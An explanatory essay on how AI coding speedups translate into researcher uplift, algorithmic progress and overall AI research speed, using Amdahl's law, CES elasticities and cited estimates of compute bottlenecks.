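# How AI coding speedups translate into faster AI research progress

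## Four speedups that are easily confused

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) use their own AI systems to help build the next ones. By late 2026 these systems write most of the code at the leading companies, and people who work with them commonly report finishing tasks several times faster. How much this speeds up AI progress is a separate question, because AI research also requires ideas, good judgment about which ones to test, and a great deal of computing power to run the tests. If only coding gets faster, research as a whole speeds up by a smaller factor, and people disagree about how much smaller.

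Forecasts of AI progress depend heavily on that factor, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reports that experts disagree about whether automated research could dramatically speed up progress in the coming decade. Company safety rules also depend on it. Anthropic, the maker of Claude, ties one threshold to a doubling of its overall pace of progress. METR, an outside evaluator, judged it plausible in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that Anthropic's models of July 2026 had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

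### How an idea becomes part of a model

Most AI research follows a cycle that starts with an idea, such as a new way to filter the training data or a change to how the model learns from it. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath et al., 2026) describes the work that follows. A researcher designs an experiment, which involves writing and debugging code and putting together a dataset. The experiment then runs on specialised chips that are expensive to buy or rent. A small experiment may need little attention while it runs, but a large one spreads over many machines, and somebody has to watch it for signs of failure. The researcher then reads the results, which may suggest the next idea.

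AI helps with some parts of this cycle more than others. The clearest gains have come from coding agents, which are AI programs that write, run and correct code with little supervision. Chan and colleagues found only limited data on how well AI monitors and repairs large runs. They also cite an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes beating human experts. Researchers call this skill research taste, meaning the ability to judge which ideas and experiments are worth pursuing and to interpret the results.

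Ideas that survive testing go into a final training run, which produces the model the company releases. *Experiment compute* is the computing power used to test research ideas, and *training compute* is the computing power used to train the models the company deploys. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) estimates that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research and development compute in 2024, only about a tenth of it on final runs. The share was 12% at Z.ai and 23% at MiniMax, two smaller Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest covers experiments at various scales, but also synthetic data and unreleased models. Three companies are a small sample, and the estimates have wide error bars. Even so, testing ideas evidently requires heavy spending on chips as well as salaries, and faster coding does not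 supply more chips.

### The four quantities

The *coding speedup*, the narrowest of the four, is how many times faster a given piece of coding work gets done with AI than without it. If a four-hour job now takes one hour, the coding speedup on that job is four. The amount of code people produce is a different measure, because people who code faster may also spend more or less of their day coding. Kwa (2026) includes this effect in a model of Anthropic's output.

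*Researcher uplift* is how many times faster a researcher would have to do all of their work, without AI, for the speedup to be as useful as AI assistance. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, explained the idea in *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* (April 2026). Researcher uplift is four if a company would be indifferent between keeping AI and having all its technical staff do everything, including meetings and thinking, four times as fast without it.

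Uplift is usually smaller than the coding speedup because coding is only part of the job, and the hours that AI does not shorten limit the total gain (Amdahl's law gives the exact limit). Greenblatt guessed, with low confidence, that uplift at Anthropic was about 1.55, compared with about 1.75 for research engineering alone. Uplift could exceed the coding speedup if an AI system had excellent research taste but was mediocre at programming.

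The next speedup is the *algorithmic progress multiplier*, which is how many times faster algorithmic progress goes with AI help than without it. Algorithmic progress, or software progress, means improvement in what a model can do for a given amount of training compute, through better methods and data. For example, *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that the training time needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI language model from 2019, on a standard measure of text prediction fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026.

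This multiplier is smaller than researcher uplift because faster researchers still share the same chips. Someone who works four times as fast may have four times as many experiments ready to run but no more compute to run them on. She can use some of the time she saves to catch bugs before launching a run or to think longer about which run to launch, but she will spend some of it waiting for compute.

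The broadest quantity is the *overall progress speedup*, which is how many times faster total AI capability grows, counting both algorithmic progress and growth in training compute. Researchers often combine the two into *effective compute*, which is training compute multiplied by the efficiency gained through algorithmic progress. A company that doubles its training compute while its methods become three times as efficient has six times the effective compute. AI assistance to researchers speeds up algorithmic progress but does not, at least directly, make training compute grow faster, so the overall speedup is even smaller than the speedup in algorithmic progress.

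Greenblatt calculated how the last three quantities relate, starting with a researcher uplift of 4. Using a formula that gives labour slightly more weight than compute, he gets an algorithmic progress multiplier of about 2.15. He attributes two thirds of AI progress to algorithms and one third to training compute. Only the algorithmic part speeds up, so overall progress is about 1.75 times as fast.

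The two-thirds figure may be too high. Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates that algorithmic efficiency improves three- to tenfold per year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold per year since 2010. On those numbers, algorithms contribute between 40% and 60% of the growth in effective compute. At 40%, the same uplift of 4 would make overall progress only about one and a half times as fast. The data on training compute since 2024 are thin, so it is hard to say which share is right.

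Measuring overall progress also requires a scale. One option is the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) discusses another, pretraining loss. Pretraining loss measures how well a raw model compresses text, but it doesn't capture the effects of the later training that teaches the model to solve problems and assist people. Progress could look faster on one scale than on the other.

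The overall progress speedup from AI compares the present with a hypothetical present in which nobody has AI help, so it differs from a company's speedup between two dates. In November 2026, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported a speedup between two dates. It said Anthropic was developing AI about twice as quickly as a year earlier, on the day that the evaluation organisation METR released its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A company that hired more people and bought more chips during the year could double its pace without any AI help.

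### Four meanings of "productivity uplift"

Greenblatt wrote his post because Anthropic had announced a fourfold productivity uplift from its model Claude Mythos Preview, based on a staff survey, without publishing the survey question. He pointed out that "productivity uplift" could mean at least four things with very different implications. One is serial labour acceleration, or researcher uplift, in which the existing staff work faster. The others are parallel labour acceleration, acceleration of current work, and the share of work done by AI.

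*Parallel labour acceleration* is how many times larger the company would have to be to do as well without AI as it does now with it, if the new people were as skilled and well informed as the present staff. A given factor of parallel acceleration is worth much less than the same factor of serial acceleration, partly because some steps have to wait for others. Epoch AI, a research institute, gives the example of a robot factory, which could not double its productivity in ten minutes however many engineers it added, because someone must find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times. The same is true of AI experiments whenever researchers need one result to choose what to try next. People working side by side also duplicate each other's efforts, which *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls the "stepping on toes" effect.

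*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* (Greenblatt and Lifland) compares imaginary companies and assumes that the value of extra staff rises as a power of headcount. The exponent is 0.7 between 800 and 4,000 employees and 0.3 between 4,000 and 200,000. On that assumption, a fiftyfold increase from 4,000 people is worth about as much as making the original 4,000 three times faster. The exponents are judgment calls, which Greenblatt and Lifland chose to be cautious. In practice, people may not distinguish between having more workers and having faster ones. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, asking some questions about time and another about how many copies of the respondent without AI an employer would need. METR expected larger answers to the question about copies but did not clearly find them.

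*Acceleration of current work* is how much longer last week's work would have taken without AI. It differs from researcher uplift because last week's work includes tasks that people took on only because AI made them quick. For example, a researcher might have AI build an interactive dashboard in twenty minutes that would have taken two days by hand. That is a large speedup, but without AI she would have skipped the dashboard, and her project would hardly have suffered. In the METR survey, the median respondent reported a threefold gain in speed, while the median gains in the value of work ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold, depending on the question.

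The *share of work done by AI* is the easiest of the four to count but the hardest to convert into a speedup. If AI writes 90% of the code, it doesn't follow that people do only a tenth of the work, or that everything goes ten times faster. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a measure of this kind, the extent to which AI performs the company's research and development.

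Suppose, with invented numbers, that a researcher used to spend 20 hours of a 40-hour week on code and 20 hours on everything else. AI now writes 90% of her code, which saves 18 hours of typing and debugging, but she spends 6 hours telling the AI what she wants and checking what it wrote. Her coding takes 8 hours instead of 20, a coding speedup of 2.5, and the same week's work takes 28 hours instead of 40, a researcher uplift of about 1.4. Using Greenblatt's constants, that uplift gives an algorithmic progress multiplier of about 1.2 and an overall progress speedup of about 1.14. Even if instructing and checking the AI took no time, the week's work would still take 22 hours, an uplift of about 1.8. For an uplift of 10, she would have to finish all of it in 4 hours.

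### A faster pace and a lasting one

Everything so far concerns speed at a given moment. Greenblatt says his conversion is for instantaneous progress and sets aside diminishing returns to research. Returns diminish because each discovery can be made only once, and later improvements of the same size take more work. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) mentions two easy gains that AI research has already used up: removing duplicated text from web training data, and balancing model size and the amount of training data better.

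Economists have a standard way to write this down, which Cunningham and colleagues apply to AI. Let A be algorithmic efficiency and R the amount of research effort, counting both people and compute. In a common version of the model, the growth rate of A is

R^λ / A^β

where λ measures how much additional effort helps at any one time, and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is positive and R stays fixed, growth slows as A rises. Steady progress therefore takes ever more research effort. In their rough calibration, efficiency and effort have both been tripling every year.

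Suppose that AI assistance doubles research effort overnight, and that effort then keeps tripling every year. If λ equals one, algorithmic progress at first runs twice as fast. But researchers use up the easier ideas sooner, so the pace gradually returns to a tripling per year. The doubling leaves research seven or eight months ahead of where it would otherwise have been. Sustaining the doubled pace would require research effort to grow ninefold every year instead of threefold.

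AI assistance might itself supply some of that growth, since better algorithms make better models and better models help more with research. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that this loop could sustain an acceleration without ever more people and chips if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index raised research productivity by at least 15%. They roughly estimate that each point has raised it by about 9% since coding agents appeared, and they think this figure has been rising.

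*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 for the returns to research effort, where any value above 1 means that progress accelerates. This threshold applies once AI has taken over all of AI research, when better software directly enlarges the research workforce. That feedback loop is weaker while people still do part of the work. The estimates also come from limited historical data, and a shortage of experiment compute could hold back even a fully automated laboratory.

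## From faster coding to a more productive researcher

Estimates of researcher uplift from a coding speedup usually start with Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl formulated in 1967. It gives the speedup of a whole process when only one part gets faster. *Amdahl's law and agentic coding* uses the example of a recipe with 15 minutes of chopping and 45 minutes of roasting. Buying pre-cut vegetables reduces the preparation to one minute, making it fifteen times as fast, but dinner takes 46 minutes instead of 60, only 1.3 times as fast.

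### Amdahl's law for a researcher

Suppose a project takes a researcher T hours without AI, and coding makes up a share f of that time. Coding then takes fT hours and everything else takes (1 − f)T hours. With AI she codes s times as fast, so the coding takes fT/s hours, while everything else takes as long as it did before. Her speedup is the old time divided by the new time. T cancels, which leaves

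1 / ((1 − f) + f/s)

If she used to spend half her time coding (f = 0.5) and now codes eight times as fast (s = 8), her overall speedup is 1 / (0.5 + 0.0625), or 1.78. A 40-hour project now takes 22.5 hours. A coding speedup of 100 would raise her overall speedup only to 1.98. Even if the code appeared instantly, the other 20 hours of work would remain, so no coding speedup can make her more than twice as fast. Steve Newman has used this kind of reasoning against *AI 2027*, a forecast of very rapid AI progress.

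The arithmetic is correct for a researcher who does the same project in the same way as before, but people tend to change what they do when code takes less time and effort to write.

### When researchers change what they do

A researcher who can get code quickly might run more ablations, which are experiments that remove one component of a method at a time to see which ones matter. She might also build tools that make her results easier to read. She can replace some of her thinking with code, too. Instead of spending a day working out which of two data filters is better, she can write both and try them on a small model. Anthropic (2025) interviewed 53 of its engineers and researchers, one of whom described running many copies of Claude at once, each exploring a different approach to the same problem.

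If she chooses well, these changes can only help her, because she could always have kept her old mix of work. Amdahl's law therefore gives the minimum she can gain from a given coding speedup, although people often quote it as the maximum. *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* (Cunningham, 2026) derives both this lower bound and an upper bound, the full coding speedup, which she would reach only if code could replace everything else she does. Her productivity would therefore rise by a factor of between 1.78 and 8.

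Where she falls in that range depends on the *elasticity of substitution*, written σ, which measures how easily more of one input makes up for less of another. The standard formula for combining two inputs with a fixed elasticity is called CES, for "constant elasticity of substitution". Let n be the amount of code she produces and o the amount of other work she does, each as a multiple of its level before AI. Her research output, on the same scale, is

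Y = [β·n^ρ + (1 − β)·o^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here β is the share of her time that she spent coding before AI, the same quantity as f above. AI multiplies the code she can write in an hour by g, the coding speedup. She then divides her week between coding and other work so as to make Y as large as possible. With the best division, her researcher uplift is

U = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1))

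Cunningham and Kwa both derive this formula. When σ is zero, it becomes 1 / (β/g + 1 − β), which is Amdahl's law, and extra code is useless without more of the other work to go with it. When σ is 1, it becomes U = g^β, which economists call the Cobb-Douglas case, and she keeps spending the same share of her time on code. When σ is above 1, she shifts her time towards coding.

The results for β = 0.5 and g = 8 are as follows, with code and other work as multiples of their old levels.

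| σ | Researcher uplift | Share of time now spent coding | Code produced | Other work done |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (Amdahl) | 1.78 | 11% | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| 0.5 | 2.18 | 26% | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.83 | 50% | 8 | 1 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 89% | 14.2 | 0.2 |

A coding speedup of 8 is thus compatible with an uplift below 2 or above 4, so we can't work out the uplift from the coding speedup alone.

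Neither end of the table is very plausible. In the bottom row, the researcher does about a fifth of the reading, planning and discussion she used to do, yet is four and a half times as productive. In the top row, extra code helps her only if her other work grows in proportion, although even a routine ablation can save some guesswork. Time records would help narrow the range, because we could work out σ from the share of their time researchers spent coding before and after they had AI. Kwa instead works backwards from the amount of code that Anthropic's staff produce.

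The limit on her gains also depends on σ. With β = 0.5 and σ = 0.5, instant coding would give an uplift of 4 instead of 2. When σ is 1 or higher, there is no limit.

These differences matter because the coding speedups are large. Cunningham calculates that if AI made half of somebody's work 1.1 times as fast, output would rise by 4.8% at σ = 0 and 5.0% at σ = 2, so the choice of σ would hardly matter. He also warns against relying on a single elasticity when the time savings are large. For example, a researcher's next thousand extra experiments might replace almost no thought, even if the first ten might replace a good deal.

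### How much of the job is coding

All of these figures assume that coding took up half the job before AI. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he is quite unsure of it. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI said coding and debugging took more time than forming hypotheses and planning, even for senior people, which is compatible with half the job or rather more. For ordinary software developers, an article from the technology publisher O'Reilly puts writing code at only about 20% of the job, or 30% to 40% including debugging.

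With a coding speedup of 8, the choice of share changes the uplift a great deal.

| Old coding share | σ = 0 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 | Limit under Amdahl's law |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 1.21 | 1.32 | 1.52 | 2.4 | 1.25 |
| 40% | 1.54 | 1.82 | 2.30 | 3.8 | 1.67 |
| 50% | 1.78 | 2.18 | 2.83 | 4.5 | 2 |
| 70% | 2.58 | 3.34 | 4.29 | 5.9 | 3.33 |

At σ = 1, raising the coding share from 20% to 70% nearly triples the uplift. For a researcher who spends half her time coding, varying the elasticity across its whole range changes the uplift by about as much. Some of the disagreement about the share may come from what people count as coding. AI can probably help a researcher find out why a run crashed, for example, so hours spent on that kind of debugging belong in β here. AI may also help with work other than coding, but the formula leaves that help out. Kwa calculates that if AI made that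 other work 1.3 times as fast, an uplift of 2.83 would rise to 3.22.

It is also easy to put the wrong share into the formula, because β is the share of time that coding took *before* AI, whereas surveys and usage logs normally record how people spend their time now. Cunningham works through a fivefold speedup on tasks that take 10% of somebody's time. At σ = 2, output rises by 40% if 10% was the old share, but by only 8.7% if 10% is the new one. When AI-assisted work can easily replace other work, people move towards it, so a task that takes 10% of their time today took far less before and mattered less to what they produced. At σ = 0 the two figures are reversed, and at σ = 1 both are 17.5%.

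An example in a study of coding transcripts by METR (2026) shows that a researcher's uplift depends on whether it is calculated from the work she does now or the work she did before AI. She spends four hours coding with AI at four times the normal speed, and four hours in meetings. Without AI, the same work would take 16 hours of coding and four of meetings, which is 20 hours instead of eight, an uplift of 2.5. If she also divided her day equally before AI, she could now finish her old day's work in one hour of coding and four of meetings, which is five hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.6.

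### Code that adds little

The two answers differ because the researcher now produces four times as much code for the same number of meetings, and the additional code is probably worth less to her than the code she wrote before. In a note on how people switch between tasks, METR (2026) shows that, under some simplifying assumptions,

uplift on old tasks ≤ uplift in value ≤ uplift on new tasks

Uplift on old tasks, the speedup given by Amdahl's law, understates the uplift in value because it leaves out the benefit of switching to tasks that AI has made faster. Uplift on new tasks, or how much AI speeds up the work people do now, overstates it because it includes tasks that are worth doing only with AI. In the example, if σ = 1, the uplift in value is the square root of 4, or 2, which lies between the old-task uplift of 1.6 and the new-task uplift of 2.5.

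With larger speedups, the upper figure can be almost unrelated to value. Cunningham imagines spending five minutes a day using ChatGPT for literature reviews that would have taken him eight hours. He appears to be doing 16 hours of work in an eight-hour day, an uplift of 2. But under the formula, his output rises by only about 5% if he also spent five minutes a day on reviews before AI (σ = 1). If he used to spend less time on them and spends more now because AI made them faster, the gain is smaller, about 1% at σ = 2.

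Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such work "Cadillac tasks", meaning tasks that nobody would have done when they took more effort but that people do in large quantities once AI has made them easy. One of the two began building personal apps when Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, became able to produce a working app in a single attempt. Each app would once have taken him months, but he had built essentially none even after earlier tools reduced the effort, which suggests that he never valued them much. The time saved on tasks like these can overstate the gain in value by an arbitrarily large factor.

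They still have some value, however. Kwa gives examples from METR, such as a tool that draws the dependencies between a project's tasks, and says that most people there get a speedup of less than 25x on such code. An hour spent on it therefore replaces less than 25 hours of work by hand. If people could have spent that hour on core work and sensibly chose this code instead, each hour of work by hand that it replaced must be worth at least 1/25 of an hour of core coding.

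In the August 2025 Anthropic survey, staff estimated that they would not have done 27% of their Claude-assisted work without Claude. The METR transcript study suggests that the share can be higher when measured by time saved. METR had a language model read 5,305 transcripts from seven of its technical staff and estimate how long the same work would have taken an experienced engineer without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of about 1.5 for some people to about 13 for one. One staff member went through eight finished pieces of code and found that about three and a half were work they would not have done without AI. These made up about 47% of the estimated time. Both samples are very small, but METR treats the time savings as a rough upper limit on the real uplift, and that seems right.

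A related problem arises when the speedup is uneven. Suppose, with invented numbers, that half of a researcher's 20 weekly hours of coding went on plots and small scripts, which AI makes 20 times as fast, and half on the core training code, where mistakes have serious consequences and AI only doubles her speed. The 20 hours of coding now take five and a half, which is a speedup of 3.6, well below the 11 she would get by averaging the two speedups. Under Amdahl's law, her uplift is 1.57. If asked how much faster AI makes her, she may well think of the plots and give too high a number.

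All of this assumes that people know how much AI helps with each task and divide their time accordingly. If they don't, their real uplift could fall below even Amdahl's figure. Kwa suggests that people may write more code than is useful because coding with AI is fun. They may also misjudge how much time AI saves them. In METR's randomised trial of early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI but believed it had made them faster. METR (2026) thinks AI probably does speed developers up now, though it considers its later trial unreliable because many developers refused to work without AI.

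### Checking what AI writes

AI also creates work. In the Anthropic survey, people reported spending less time on average on the kinds of task they used Claude for, but some spent considerably more. Those who spent more said they had to debug and clean up Claude's code, and that code they hadn't written took more effort to understand.

Suppose that for every hour of coding that AI replaces, a researcher spends 15 minutes checking the result. Work that once took her eight hours now takes one hour to produce and two to check, so her coding speedup is about 2.7 rather than 8. With half her time on coding, her uplift falls from 1.78 to 1.45 at σ = 0, and from 2.83 to 1.63 at σ = 1. Faster AI would not help much, because even if the code appeared instantly, the checking would limit the coding speedup to 4. Reallocating time doesn't remove this limit, since more code also means more checking. If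 a colleague does the checking, the researcher's own estimate of her speedup will not include that time.

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that something like this has happened inside the company. As its engineers began to produce more code, human review became a new bottleneck, which the company describes as a sign of Amdahl's law. Claude now also reviews every proposed change. In a retrospective test, this automated review would have caught roughly a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai, which is useful but evidently still leaves many for people to find.

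There is much more data on ordinary software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code. It compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from a year earlier. Developers who adopted everything from autocomplete to autonomous agents wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and made 1.3 times as many releases. Demirer and colleagues attribute the shrinking gains to the human work that remains at each later stage, such as reviewing changes and preparing releases. They estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between what AI produces and the human effort that must follow.

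If the same elasticity held between a researcher's code and the rest of her work, our researcher with β = 0.5 and g = 8 would have an uplift of 1.95, and instant coding would give her only 2.5, which is close to Amdahl's law. But the estimate describes how software gets from one stage of production to the next, and research may be more flexible. A researcher can throw away most of her code once she has seen the result, so much of it never needs review or release. Some of Anthropic's engineers said that they hand throwaway research code straight to Claude and keep the difficult design problems for themselves. However, an unnoticed bug can produce a convincing but wrong result, and she may then spend weeks and a lot of computing power following it up. How much checking she can safely skip probably depends on how much time and computing power the next experiment needs.

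## From more productive researchers to faster progress

How much researchers gain from working faster on the same chips depends on how well they can choose what to run. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a team has enough compute for ten experiments a month and used to need the whole month to prepare them. With an uplift of 2.83, it can prepare 28. Real teams fall somewhere between two extremes. If the researchers could tell in advance which ten experiments would teach them the most, they would lose little by dropping the other 18. If they couldn't tell at all, the team would learn no faster than before.

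The research value of compute also depends on researchers. Tadepalli (2026) points out in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration* that chips are useless until somebody has an experiment worth running. Forecasters therefore treat labour and experiment compute as two inputs to algorithmic progress and ask how much each contributes.

### Greenblatt's formula

In his post for Redwood Research, Greenblatt combines the two inputs like this:

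algorithmic progress multiplier = (researcher uplift)^0.55 × (experiment compute)^0.45

Experiment compute is measured as a multiple of what the company would otherwise have. The exponents add up to one, so doubling both inputs doubles the pace. If compute stays the same, the second factor equals one, and each 1% of extra uplift speeds up algorithmic progress by about 0.55%. This is the Cobb-Douglas formula again, with researchers and experiment compute in place of code and other work.

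The next step applies Greenblatt's split of AI progress, two thirds from algorithms and one third from training compute:

overall progress speedup = 2/3 × (algorithmic progress multiplier) + 1/3

An uplift of 4 therefore gives a multiplier of 4^0.55, or about 2.15, and an overall speedup of about 1.75. Doubling the overall rate of progress would take a multiplier of 2.5, which requires an uplift of about 5.3. As Greenblatt understands it, the forecasting model of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, requires an uplift of about 8 for the same doubling.

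The researcher who used to spend half her time coding and now codes eight times as fast had an uplift of 1.78 under Amdahl's law and 2.83 under Cobb-Douglas. If all her colleagues had the same uplift, the algorithmic progress multiplier would be 1.37 or 1.77, respectively, and overall progress would be about 1.25 or 1.5 times as fast.

The exponents are Greenblatt's own judgement. He also finds labour exponents of 0.3 and 0.7 somewhat plausible, and using either one changes the results a good deal. Each cell in the two middle columns gives the algorithmic multiplier followed by the overall speedup.

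| Labour exponent | Uplift of 1.78 | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift needed to double overall progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.19, 1.13 | 1.37, 1.24 | 21 |
| 0.55 | 1.37, 1.25 | 1.77, 1.51 | 5.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.50, 1.33 | 2.07, 1.71 | 3.7 |

Company budgets offer a rough check on these exponents. Cunningham and colleagues show that if a company divides its spending optimally between inputs, each input's share equals its exponent. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models, which suggests a labour exponent nearer 0.33 than 0.55. But salaries pay for headcount, while uplift measures speed, and a 1% increase in speed adds more to progress than a 1% increase in headcount. If 1% more staff is worth about 0.7% more speed, as Greenblatt and Lifland assumed, the same budget implies an exponent of about 0.42 in Greenblatt's formula. That fits his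 range, though perhaps the lower half better than the upper. This is weak evidence, since companies may not divide their spending optimally and the cost estimate dates from 2024.

The calculation also assumes that AI assistance leaves experiment compute unchanged, but coding agents run on chips that could otherwise run experiments. Cunningham and colleagues cite a July 2026 report by OpenAI that the share of its research compute used by internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. They don't know how large that share is now. If it were 10%, experiment compute would fall by 10% and the multiplier would drop from 1.77 to 1.69.

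A company whose researchers have become more productive can also buy more chips, and Tadepalli argues that it has a strong incentive to increase its research compute in proportion. If it multiplied both researcher productivity and research compute by 2.83, algorithmic progress would be 2.83 times as fast, but much of that speedup would come from the extra chips it bought.

### How far labour can replace compute

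As with code and other work, the gains from extra labour have a ceiling only if the elasticity of substitution is below one. Greenblatt's formula sets the elasticity at one, so it has no ceiling. He thinks the formula is roughly right for changes of less than about thirtyfold and is less sure beyond that. The table below shows the algorithmic progress multiplier under the CES formula if experiment compute stays fixed and labour has a weight of 0.55.

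| σ between labour and compute | Uplift of 1.78 | Uplift of 2.83 | Uplift of 100 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.32 | 1.55 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 1.37 | 1.77 | 12.6 | none |
| 2 | 1.40 | 1.89 | 35 | none |

For an uplift of 2.83, moving the elasticity σ from 0.5 to 2 changes the multiplier less than moving the labour exponent from 0.3 to 0.7. The labour exponent is therefore the more important unknown for present speedups, unless σ is close to zero. At an uplift of 100, which might follow if AI took over nearly all of the research, σ matters a great deal. Most of the dispute about σ concerns that later situation.

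People who expect a low ceiling point out that researchers eventually have to test their ideas in large experiments. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many innovations "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Other innovations look good only at large scale. Training a model to reason at length before it answers would probably have been a waste of time with GPT-2, though it became very important for models the size of GPT-4 and GPT-5. Someone who had the idea in 2019 could not have shown its value with a small experiment.

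Large experiments also take time. If a run lasts three weeks and the next one depends on its result, a faster researcher still waits three weeks. More chips may not help much either, since they allow more runs at once but don't necessarily shorten each one. Greenblatt leaves this difference out of his formula because he doubts it changes the answer much in practice.

However, researchers can learn a lot from small runs. If a test with a thousandth of the compute of a frontier run reliably predicts results at full size, a company can test a thousand ideas with the compute of one frontier run. Better researchers, or better AI, might find ways to predict from even smaller runs, which would be as good as having more compute. They could also choose experiments better and stop hopeless runs sooner.

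Another argument against a ceiling appeals to symmetry. A company with OpenAI's chips but researchers who think ten times as slowly as OpenAI's would surely make much slower progress. If slowing researchers down from their present speed would do so much harm, it would be quite a coincidence if speeding them up did almost no good. A defender of the ceiling could reply that the slow company would have more chips than it could use, while researchers at real companies constantly ask for more. On this view, the coincidence arises because companies buy chips and hire people until neither is in great surplus. That seems a fair reply to the claim that a ceiling is absurd, but it doesn't settle how low the ceiling is.

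Some evidence suggests that adding AI labour eventually yields little further progress, even when experiments are cheap. Cunningham and colleagues describe a METR study from July 2026 in which AI agents tried to speed up the training of NanoGPT, a small language model. The agents found improvements cheaply at first, but their progress roughly levelled off once a run had cost a few thousand dollars, and their returns diminished much faster than those to human labour. The results come from a single run on one task, and newer models may keep making progress for longer. Still, the agents seem to have stopped finding new ideas, and a shortage of compute for experiments was not obviously what limited them.

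### What company spending shows

As chips got cheaper, the share of companies' budgets going to wages fell. If labour and raw compute were strong complements, meaning that each is of little use without more of the other, the share going to compute would have fallen instead, because companies would have bought only enough to keep their researchers busy and saved the rest. The falling wage share therefore seems to be evidence against the ceiling. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) turned this argument into a statistical estimate.

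They collected data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, 27 observations in all, each covering one company in one year. If companies minimise their costs, then

ln(K/H) = constant + σ × ln(w/r)

where K is research compute, H is headcount, w is the average wage and r is the price of compute. If compute becomes 1% cheaper relative to wages, companies use σ% more compute per employee. When σ is above 1, they buy so much more that compute takes a larger share of the budget. Whitfill and Wu estimated a σ of 2.58, which would make compute and labour easy to substitute for each other.

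They then tried a second version, in which the input is the number of experiments a company could run at close to frontier size. These experiments use more compute as companies train larger models, so the price of each one has risen faster than wages, even though the price of a single calculation has fallen. Companies still devoted a growing share of their budgets to these experiments, as they would if there were no good alternative. The estimate of σ in this version is −0.10. A negative elasticity is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra labour achieves nothing without more experiments.

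Whitfill and Wu repeated both estimates with different samples and methods. Standard errors are in brackets.

| Sample or method | σ with raw compute | σ with near-frontier experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Main estimate | 2.58 (0.34) | −0.10 (0.18) |
| From 2020 onwards | 1.49 (0.67) | −0.77 (0.46) |
| Without 2024 | 2.64 (0.45) | −0.13 (0.13) |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 (0.56) | −0.01 (0.28) |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 (0.10) | −0.13 (0.12) |
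| Local wages as an instrument for relative prices | 2.77 (0.31) | 0.13 (0.38) |

Whitfill and Wu describe the results as qualitatively similar throughout, but this overstates the consistency of the raw-compute version. With a different calculation of compute prices, its estimate falls to 0.89, which is slightly below one, on the complements side, and hard to distinguish from Cobb-Douglas.

The data are a bigger problem. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed that every company used a third as much compute for research as for training in every year, based on a news report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. Denain and Wu's figure of about a tenth for OpenAI's final runs that year implies that research used much more compute than training. If the assumed ratio were wrong by the same factor for every company and year, the constant would absorb the error, but a ratio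 that changed over time could badly distort the results, as Whitfill and Wu acknowledge for the near-frontier version.

The assumption that research compute is a third of training compute causes a further problem in the near-frontier version, where the regression controls for training compute. Holding training compute fixed also fixes research compute, which is part of the outcome variable, so only headcount can vary. The estimate of roughly zero therefore depends on how hiring changed with relative prices, and gives no independent information about how many experiments anyone ran.

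Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, now call these findings inconclusive, which seems right. They suggest that companies could give teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute and measure the effect on progress. That would be expensive, so they also propose asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or twice of both. Until someone runs such a study, an elasticity near one is a reasonable assumption for moderate uplifts, mostly because it lies between two incompatible estimates.

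### Innovations that need scale

Compute can also limit progress after an idea has passed its tests, because some improvements save more compute the larger the training run. Hans Gundlach and colleagues compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the older design it replaced. According to Epoch AI, the Transformer matched the LSTM's performance with 6.3 times less compute in runs of 10^15 arithmetic operations, and with 26 times less in runs of 3 × 10^16. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated a saving of about 91 times at the amount of compute used for the original Transformer in 2017, according to Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*.

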